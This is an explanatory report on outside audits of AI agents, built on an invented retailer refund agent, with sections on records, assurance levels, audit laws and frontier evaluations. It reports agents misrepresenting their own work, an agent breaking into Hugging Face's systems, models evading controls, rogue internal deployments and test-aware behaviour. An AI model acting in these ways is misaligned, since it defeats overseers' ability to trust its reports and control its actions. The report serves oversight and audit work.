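# Auditing autonomous AI systems: when outside auditors can rely on a company's own records

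## What an outside audit of an AI agent is, and why it depends on the company's records

In an outside audit of an AI agent, a person or body independent of the company that runs the agent examines whether a statement about the agent's conduct is true. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. Nian, Yuan and colleagues noted in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that such agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments. Companies make statements about their agents in sales documents and procurement answers, for example that a person approves every external email or that the system logs every action. An outside auditor checks such a statement for people who cannot check it themselves.

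An outside auditor is almost never present when the agent acts, so the evidence is mostly records, most of which come from the company, its software or the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that the accounting profession's usual idea of independence, which concerns personal and financial ties, fails under these conditions. An auditor with no ties to a company can still reach a wrong conclusion from logs that the company or the agent could have altered.

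### The refund case

In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and the agent handles 200,000 requests in one year. The retailer states that a named employee approved every refund above $500 before the company paid it. The retailer's own log contains 12,000 refunds above $500. Its payment processor, the outside firm that moves the money, has records of 12,060.

The company that built the underlying model is the developer, and the retailer that uses it is the deployer (one company can be both). When a customer writes in about a broken washing machine, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and pays or refuses. Each action it takes through software, such as the order lookup or the payment, is a tool call. The reasoning text the model writes before it acts is its chain of thought. The transcript is the stored record of the whole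 run, including the instructions, reasoning text, actions and results.

The split between developer and deployer also affects the records. Under the guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers build the logging that captures tool calls and reasoning, and deployers configure it for their own setting and protect the logs. A gap in the retailer's log may therefore result from a design decision by a company with which the auditor has no contract.

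The retailer's statement about approvals is the claim. To judge it, the auditor needs criteria, which the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial results, defines as benchmarks for measurement or evaluation. Here the criteria must settle what counts as "approved", such as whether one click can approve a list of forty refunds, or whether an approval counts if the supervisor used a colleague's login. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim until it names its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them. "Our agent is safe" fails this test. The retailer's claim does better, and because it includes the word "every", a single large refund sent without approval would refute it. Auditors call an item that fails the criteria an exception.

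Assurance is how much confidence the auditor intends the conclusion to give readers. The IAASB distinguishes reasonable assurance, where the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, from limited assurance, where the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. Reliance means using a company's records, or its staff's checks, as evidence in place of some of the auditor's own work. An auditor who accepts the retailer's approval log as proof that the approvals happened is relying on the log. Auditing standards set conditions for such reliance.

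### Three parties, and some neighbouring activities

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes an assurance engagement as a relationship between a responsible party, a practitioner and users. In the refund case these are the retailer, the auditor and whoever reads the report, perhaps a fraud insurer or a bank. Either the retailer or the readers may hire the auditor. ICAEW adds that the auditor needs a reasonably definable group of readers, because otherwise there may be no way to tell whether the criteria suit them. An insurer, for example, wants to know that a person with authority looked at each large payment. A consumer group would probably care more about the refunds the agent refused, which the claim does not cover.

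Testing a model differs from auditing what an agent did. Testers set prepared tasks and measure how the model tends to behave, but the results don't show what a particular deployed agent did last March. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures a system's properties. The audits they propose for leading developers include both. They also think that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. That seems right for a claim that an agent decides refunds fairly, but less so for a claim about approvals, because a payment system that refuses to release money without an employee's sign-off works the same way whatever model the agent uses.

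Monitoring takes place while the agent runs, when the company can still block an action. After the run, according to Nian and colleagues, people can only collect the evidence that survives. Monitoring often creates the records that an auditor later reads. Like an audit, an incident investigation looks backwards, but it starts from a known harm. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reconstructed an AI agent's break-in to its systems, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An auditor starts from a claim about a whole period and has to account for acts that nobody complained about.

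### Tracing an act to a person

People usually want such an audit because they want someone to be accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition to AI and concludes that today's systems too often do not meet it, since nobody can question them, discuss their answers with them or sanction them. A refund agent can produce an explanation on request, but it has nothing to lose, so a person or a company has to answer for its conduct.

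*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable for an outcome from deserving blame for it. In its account, an answerable person owes an explanation and a justification, and is exposed to blame only if that answer fails. An employee who approved a refund to a fraudster may have a good answer, but the auditor first needs records that show who approved it.

Tracing an agent's action takes several steps. Suppose the agent paid an $800 refund. The auditor first needs to know which agent acted. If several agents share one login at the payment processor, the payment proves only that one of them made it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every agent should have a unique, persistent identifier and a designated human owner who is truly accountable, not just named on a form.

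The auditor next checks authority. The retailer lets the agent pay up to $500 alone, so the authority for the $800 payment has to come from somewhere else. The records can fail to show that source when one agent delegates to another. Nian and colleagues describe a log that holds one agent's call to an outside service but not the fact that another agent had set the task, so the auditor can see who executed the act but not who started it.

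Approval is the weakest part of the refund claim. Zhao and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation in the chat interface under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission covering that email. The confirmation shows that something happened in the interface, but not that a person authorised this message to this recipient. Likewise, an "approved: yes" field in the retailer's log is weak evidence if the agent's own software filled it in. A stronger record would tie a signed-in employee to the customer and the amount, so that an approval for $520 could not cover a payment of $5,200. Even that record would not show what the employee understood when clicking.

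The last link is who could have stopped the payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examines whether the authority, the checkpoint and the independent judgement attached to an action can still prevent or redirect its consequence. An employee who received the approval request after the money had left could not have stopped the payment. That is why the retailer's claim includes the word "before", and why the auditor needs trustworthy times as well as names.

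### Who wrote the record

Each of those links rests on a record, and how far the auditor can trust a record depends a good deal on who wrote it. Records about an agent fall into three kinds:

- Agent-written records come from the agent itself. In the refund case, one example is the agent's closing note on a request: "Manager approved, refund paid."
- System-written records come from the company's software around the agent, such as the entry that the approval screen stores when an employee signs in and clicks.
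- Outside records come from another organisation's system. The payment processor's entry for the $800 is one.

The order matters because each step outwards removes someone who could have introduced errors into the record, by accident or on purpose. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own account of its work withstands none. Logs the company controls can withstand a misbehaving agent, but not a company that wants to change them. Higher grades require an outside witness to the record, or special hardware that makes a record hard to fabricate.

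Decent evidence supports distrusting the bottom of that scale, though nearly all of it comes from agents that write software. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which is partly to be expected of a summary. More worrying for an auditor, the reports increasingly resembled the agent's original plan as the actual work departed from it.

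Agents also make outright false statements about their work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 of the user reports studied, or 10.3%, concerned agents that misrepresented their own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a count in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in 20,574 coding sessions. Both figures are shares of known failures, so neither gives the rate at which agents' reports are wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) traces the problem to agents that take a real action and then claim a larger result for it. One agent reported "All clean" based on a line that recorded only that a run had completed. A refund agent would make the same kind of error if it sent an approval request, got no reply and wrote "approved".

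System-written records are better because the agent does not write them, but an auditor still has to take the company's word for them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. The paper also found that a popular harness, SWE-agent, unintentionally lost material. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and stored neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, yet each resulting record looked orderly and contained nothing false.

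The boundary between system-written and outside records is somewhat unclear. Zhao and colleagues count a mail gateway as independent when another team in the same firm runs it. An outside auditor should probably treat that gateway's log as system-written, because the same management controls both teams, but give it more weight than a log from the agent's own team.

A record from a trustworthy source may still be irrelevant to the claim being audited. Ghanem and Al-Bander separate the question of who could have altered a record from the question of what it covers. The processor's entry is excellent evidence that $800 left the retailer's account, but it is no evidence that anyone approved the payment. The claim is about approvals, so the auditor has to go back to the approval screen's log, which belongs to the retailer.

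### Why the auditor cannot simply watch

Observing the agent directly would not free the auditor from relying on the company's records, because the year under audit is over and watching the agent now shows only how it behaves now. The volume is also a problem. The agent handled about 550 requests a day, and at five minutes each, reviewing the 12,060 large refunds alone would take about 1,000 hours. Rerunning the old requests does not help much either, because models do not reliably give the same output twice and the retailer may have changed the model since. The agent also acted inside private systems, which the auditor can see only through whatever access the company grants.

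Financial auditors already face most of this, since they too arrive after the event and work from books the client kept. They can check those books because a ledger records dealings with other people, who keep their own records. A sale in the retailer's books should match a payment at a bank, and a purchase should match a supplier's invoice. To test completeness (whether everything that happened is in the records), auditors can start from the other party's copy and trace it into the books. To test authenticity (whether what is in the records is what happened), they can start from the books and look for the other party's copy.

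Zhao and colleagues point out that, by default, an agent's log has no matching record held by someone else. In a refund run, the customer has the messages and the payment processor has a record of the payment, but only the agent's log records the order lookup, the reading of the returns policy and the judgement that a photograph shows real damage. Businesses also commonly have one person approve a payment and another make it, with an independent record of the approval, whereas agents often record their own approvals.

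The auditor can tell that 60 refunds are missing from the retailer's log only because the processor kept its own list. The agent may have paid them by a route that the log does not cover, the log may have dropped them, or an employee may have issued them by hand through the agent's account. The processor's list does not show which of these happened. If the retailer had paid its large refunds in store credit, there would be no second list, and the auditor would have a log of 12,000 refunds with no sign that any were missing.

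## The laws and commitments that call for outside audits, and who may carry them out

The main AI laws would not require the retailer in the refund case to hire an outside auditor. Legislators have aimed their audit rules mostly at frontier developers, the few companies that train the largest models, while California has started by regulating the auditors. Everything else is a proposal, a pledge or a voluntary certificate. The rules still matter to the retailer, because a bank or insurer that wants proof about the retailer's refunds will probably draw on them when deciding who counts as an independent AI auditor.

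### Illinois makes a yearly audit compulsory

Illinois has the strictest rule so far, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Its main novelty, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is that a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the audit duty starts a year later.

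The Illinois act covers few companies. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The act does not cover a deployer such as the retailer, however many payments its agent makes.

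Each large developer must write and publish a safety framework that covers how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk, and the audit largely checks whether the developer follows it. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model could get around oversight. An auditor who tests that part will need records of what agents did inside the company, so this is the part of the Illinois audit closest to the refund case. Hunton adds that developers must report incidents in which a model, outside a controlled test, deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm.

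National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the public will see redacted summaries of the audits, while the full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 also lists access and retention requirements.

Sources disagree about whether Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. DLA Piper (2026) says it was, but WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York's law already required a single audit when a developer grows large enough to qualify. DLA Piper is a law firm and so is more likely to be right about a statute, and neither source disputes that Illinois's yearly audit requirement is new.

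### The EU brings in outside bodies only in some cases

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, the provider does this check itself, without an outside body. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for such work, must assess a biometric system if the provider has not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. Notified bodies also assess some AI built into products such as medical devices, where product law already calls for them. A refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk under the Act.

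When a notified body examines a biometric system, it can see the training and testing data. If it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also get access to the trained model, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. The Act's separate duty to keep logs applies whether or not an outside body takes part.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for the listed uses from August 2026, the start date in older guides, to December 2027 at the latest. For AI built into regulated products, the latest date would be August 2028. Legislators took up the change in 2026.

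Other provisions of the Act have applied to the largest models since August 2025. A company can show that it meets them by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, meaning potential harm on the scale of the whole EU market, commit to having independent external evaluators test those models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. These tests, like other tests of a model, could not settle a claim about approvals.

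### California regulates the auditors

California nearly adopted the Illinois rule two years earlier. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2026. They would also have had to keep an unredacted copy of each report for as long as the model was available plus five years, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, does not require audits. Under that law, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims.

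Newsom signed two more laws on September 9, 2026. Neither requires any company to undergo an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (enacted text, CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework would probably qualify, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. An audit of the refund claim probably would not, because no state law in the invented case requires a person to approve refunds above $500. The retailer could then hire an unregistered auditor even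 after the registration rule takes effect.

Registration mainly requires an auditor to disclose the standards it applies and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods, though it may redact trade secrets. The act does not require auditors to pass an examination to register, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The conflict-of-interest rules have more force:

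- An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not evaluate its own work. A firm that built the retailer's approval screen could not later audit the approvals.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
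- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company while the work is going on.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The legislature removed this restriction, so an auditor can discuss a job with the company the day after finishing the audit.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep whatever it gave the company, and the documents needed to show the basis of its results, for at least ten years. It does not require the company to keep anything. If the retailer deleted its refund log after two years, the auditor's extracts might be all that was left of it. The act also gives the auditor no right of access, but the audit report must describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. A company can therefore refuse to hand over its logs, and the only consequence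 is that the auditor describes the gap in a report delivered to the company itself. The act does not require publication, so an insurer would see that description only if the retailer passed the report on.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules in a separate way, by following their profession's standards, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and covering the subjects the act requires in their report.

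### Verification organisations, and a lighter effect on lawsuits

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. An auditor can apply for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO), which marks it as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) leaves most of the entry conditions to the Government Operations Agency, but it lists what the agency must consider. The assessed company may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The organisation must not depend on the company for its operations or management. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include material misstatements in audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, the last of which is relevant because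 an auditor may hold copies of a company's transcripts.

The first draft of the certification scheme gave companies a strong reason to sign up, because certified developers would have had an affirmative defence that defeated lawsuits over injuries their AI caused. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the enacted law, an audit done under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Mondaq, a legal news site, calls the meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The enacted wording seems better for the quality of audits. If a certificate could end lawsuits, companies would have had reason to buy one from whichever auditor checked least, and courts would have had little reason to look at the evidence behind it.

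SB 813 also requires the agency, where practicable, to accept audits that a company commissioned for similar requirements elsewhere, provided they meet the law's own conditions. Relying on another auditor's work differs from relying on the company's records, but if the earlier auditor accepted an incomplete log, the later auditor's evidence will have the same gap.

### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November advice

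Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

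The order also asked for advice by November 16, 2026 on whether California should go further, for instance by placing auditors inside frontier developers' laboratories. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the agency published its advice, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that day, after consulting the state's emergency services office and outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the four experts on the panel as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

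The panel's advice would have California go further than Illinois. The state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Verification organisations would need a licence that the state could revoke. They would have sufficient access to the models and send regulators unredacted findings, whereas AB 1405 requires a report only to the audited company. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the panel wants California to consider letting officials assign auditors to developers, so that companies no longer pick their own. The advice is not binding, and the legislature, which returns on December 7, 2026, would have to pass it into law.

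### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

Congress has not passed an audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act would write AI testing requirements into federal law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September 2026, which suggests the committee had not yet voted on it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

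Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reported in July that a separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, combines third-party audits with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. If Congress passed it in that form, it could displace the Illinois act before the first audit there.

Meanwhile the largest companies have made a promise. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. National Law Review describes its four layers:

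1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring really operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both the internal team and the external auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

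If the retailer copied this arrangement, the control would be a payment system that blocks any refund above $500 until an employee approves it. Its internal audit staff would test the block, perhaps by trying to push an unapproved refund through. The outside auditor would then have to decide how much of that testing to use and how much to repeat. The accord gives no guidance on this. According to National Law Review, it does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what methods to use or whether anyone outside the company sees the results. The accord has no legal force and no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

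### What an ISO certificate covers

When asked about their agents, some companies will present a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. These systems are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its use of AI. A certification body audits the company against the standard and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

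City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reported that hundreds of British firms sell AI assurance, that many of them also develop AI, and that there are concerns about their independence and rigour. If a certification body follows ISO/IEC 42006, buyers have some reason to trust that the people it sent understood AI.

But the certificate still covers only the management system. A certification auditor at the retailer would look for a written rule on approving large refunds, a person responsible for it and some evidence that staff apply it. The retailer could pass with 60 refunds missing from its log, because this kind of certification doesn't involve comparing the log with the payment processor's list. For an auditor of the refund claim, the certificate is useful background. For example, it may help show who could change the agent's settings, but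 it is not evidence that an employee approved a given $800 payment.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The basic argument for requiring outside audits by law is that companies should not judge themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Her case grew stronger in 2026, when AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Bauer-Kahan also worries that companies will commission tests for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

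No public body is an obvious alternative to private auditors. The federal government's evaluator has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. If the government's capacity for testing is this limited, private auditors will carry out most compulsory audits.

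The objections to mandatory audits concern how well the audits would work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that organisations facing a legal requirement tend to do the minimum to comply, which makes it harder for an assessor to win support for deeper changes. During the Illinois debate, the industry group TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News. TechNet has a point about vague criteria, because an auditor needs far more judgement to decide whether a company "follows its safety framework" than whether "a named employee approved every refund above $500". But a voluntary audit against the same vague framework would be just as subjective, so the remedy is clearer criteria.

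The harder problem is who chooses and pays the auditors. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they are careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

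Requiring audits does not by itself solve that problem, and may make it worse, because every covered company then has to buy an audit and can still look for a lenient auditor. The case for mandatory audits looks much stronger if someone other than the company chooses the auditor, as the California panel suggested, or if companies and governments pay into a common fund, which Siegel-Singh proposes and Anthropic has endorsed. Illinois will be the first real test of the weaker arrangement, in which the developer hires its own auditor.

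### No rule on when to rely on the company's records

These measures have detailed rules on independence but little on evidence. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 contains a rule on when an auditor may accept a company's own records. AB 1405 requires the auditor to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but it is far from clear which standards are appropriate for AI agents. SB 813 requires the state to align its criteria with existing assurance standards where practicable, so the criteria due in May 2027 could still include a rule on reliance. BillTrack50's summary of the Illinois audits covers access, reporting, retention and publication, but not reliance. The EU's requirement that a dissatisfied notified body run its own tests comes closest, but it does not specify what should satisfy the body.

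If California required human approval of large refunds, AB 1405 would cover the retailer's audit. A registered auditor who read only the retailer's log would miss the 60 refunds absent from it, and so could not disclose that the evidence was incomplete. Whether the act required the auditor to ask the payment processor for its list would depend on which industry standard the auditor chose. An accountant doing the same job would have the AICPA's attestation standards to follow, which include requirements about the reliability of information from the company.

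## Agreeing the claim, the level of assurance, the access and the pay

Before an auditor can apply the AICPA's standards or any others, the auditor and the company have to agree on the terms of the audit. They usually do this in a signed contract called an engagement letter. For the refund audit, the letter has to settle the exact claim, how much confidence the conclusion should give readers, which systems and people the auditor can reach, and who pays. Frontier developers and their outside evaluators spent much of 2026 bargaining over the same terms, partly in public, so there is some evidence about which ones cause trouble.

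### From "the agent is safe" to a claim that records can refute

Suppose the retailer first asks for a report that its refund agent is safe. No record could establish that, so the auditor asks what the report's readers fear. The insurer fears that the agent will pay out large sums that it should not. To prevent this, the retailer has employees approve large refunds. A claim that they do so would be more usable, but it doesn't specify what counts as large, which employees approve the refunds, whether they approve all of them, or whether they do so before the money leaves. Adding these details gives the claim in the invented case, that over the year a named employee approved every refund above $500 before the company paid it.

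Some of those words still need definitions, and the most important is "every refund". If it means every refund in the retailer's log, the auditor tests 12,000 refunds, the other 60 fall outside the audit, and the claim may well pass. If it means every refund the payment processor paid out, the retailer has to account for all 12,060. The agent might also pay a $900 refund as two payments of $450, so the parties should decide whether linked payments count as one refund.

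They should also decide how to treat a refund with no surviving approval record. An auditor would normally call it an exception, because nothing supports the claim that it was approved. The retailer will want to call it a filing error, and will argue harder for that once it knows how many such refunds there are.

The retailer may ask to soften "every" to "at least 99%". If employees really approved all 12,000 logged refunds and none of the other 60, the approval rate would be 99.5%, and the softer claim would be true. That might satisfy an insurer who cares about average losses, but it should not satisfy one who worries that a fraudster has found a way around the approval screen, because all 60 unapproved refunds could be fraudulent.

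Claims about frontier models need the same treatment. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, wants developers to be able to make four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it. As set out in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the claims are:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
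2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning that led towards subversion.

The claim about internal use is the most similar to the refund claim. It covers what happened over a period, one counterexample refutes it, and only complete records can support it. The claim about detection is different, because an auditor could read every transcript and still not know what the company's monitors would have missed. To test it, the auditor has to plant examples and see whether the monitors catch them. The retailer's equivalent would be a claim that the payment system blocks any unapproved refund, which the auditor could test by trying to send one.

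Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves, so that they do more than validate approaches the company picked in advance. Claims written by the company can be true but irrelevant. The retailer could claim that every refund in its approval queue has a named approver, which is almost bound to be true if refunds leave the queue only when someone approves them. An audit of that claim would not cover the agent's other routes to the payment processor.

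### Reasonable and limited assurance

Under ISAE 3000 (Revised), the auditor and the company choose between reasonable and limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor could write, "In our opinion, a named employee approved every refund above $500 before payment." With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and could write only that nothing had come to their attention to make them believe the claim is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect the decisions of the report's readers. Limited assurance must still be meaningful to those readers. The standard sets no percentage for either level.

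For reasonable assurance in the refund audit, the auditor would study how the approval screen works, test whether it worked throughout the year, compare the log with the processor's list and trace a selection of refunds back to employees' sign-ins. For limited assurance, the auditor might ask the finance manager how approvals work, compare monthly totals and follow up anything odd.

Comparing totals with the processor would reveal the 60 missing refunds. An auditor giving limited assurance would then have to investigate, because the standard requires further work when an auditor learns of a possible material misstatement. But an auditor who never asked for the processor's totals could honestly write that nothing had come to their attention. The letter should therefore require the comparison even for limited assurance.

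The level of assurance doesn't determine how much an audit covers. A limited-assurance audit can cover a whole year, while a reasonable-assurance audit may cover a single week. Reasonable assurance is also not certainty, because employees who collude and forge documents can deceive the auditor even when the audit is well planned. Under the standard, the auditor may not agree to drop from reasonable to limited assurance partway through without a reasonable justification. This rule protects readers when a company expects bad results.

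### Four levels for frontier developers

Readers can't tell directly from either of these levels how far the auditor depended on the company's honesty. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale that does show this, the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), designed for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
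| AAL-1 | Mainly one system and its properties | Much of what the company supplies | Yes. It matches the best current practice, and the proposal makes it the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company as well as in one system | Less, though company statements still count | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, but the auditor cannot yet rule out serious deception | Not yet |
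| AAL-4 | The same range, in enough depth to expose a company that is trying to deceive | Nothing that would let a materially significant deception succeed | Not yet |

At roughly AAL-1, the retailer's auditor would read an approval log that the retailer exported. At something like AAL-2, the auditor would query the approval system directly, interview supervisors and find out who could alter the system's entries. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to catch managers who had forged both approvals and the matching sign-in records. A developer whose agents work only on its own computers is harder to audit than the retailer, because it may have no equivalent of the payment processor's list.

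Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. If the retailer replaced the model in June or raised the limit to $800, a conclusion about the spring would no longer describe the agent that customers deal with.

### What METR could check at four developers

Early in 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried a company-wide assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined "rogue deployments", in which a set of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

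Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. It also gave METR non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR could check the capabilities by running its own tests, but it depended far more on what the companies told it about internal use and monitoring. It also relied on each company to hand over its most capable model, and would have found it hard to detect a company holding one back. An auditor who asks the retailer for "all" its refunds has the same problem.

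At Anthropic, METR had additional evidence from a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A member of Anthropic's staff had started the exercise separately, and METR used the findings alongside the information that Anthropic supplied.

METR let the companies remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, nothing METR left out for this reason was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the companies had removed interesting supporting details without any note in the text. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about which omissions were important enough to note.

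The companies had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor changes. That improved on earlier arrangements, in which some evaluation reports needed the company's approval.

A weaker term let any company withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company joined and withdrew. If the retailer had the same right, it could cancel the audit on the day the auditor asked about the 60 refunds, and the insurer might never learn that an audit had begun.

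METR acknowledged that it accepted such terms because its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. This affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a buyer choosing among them would want those comparisons.

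### OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026

METR's assessment was periodic. Pressure for closer access grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. It wanted embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with an employee's access.

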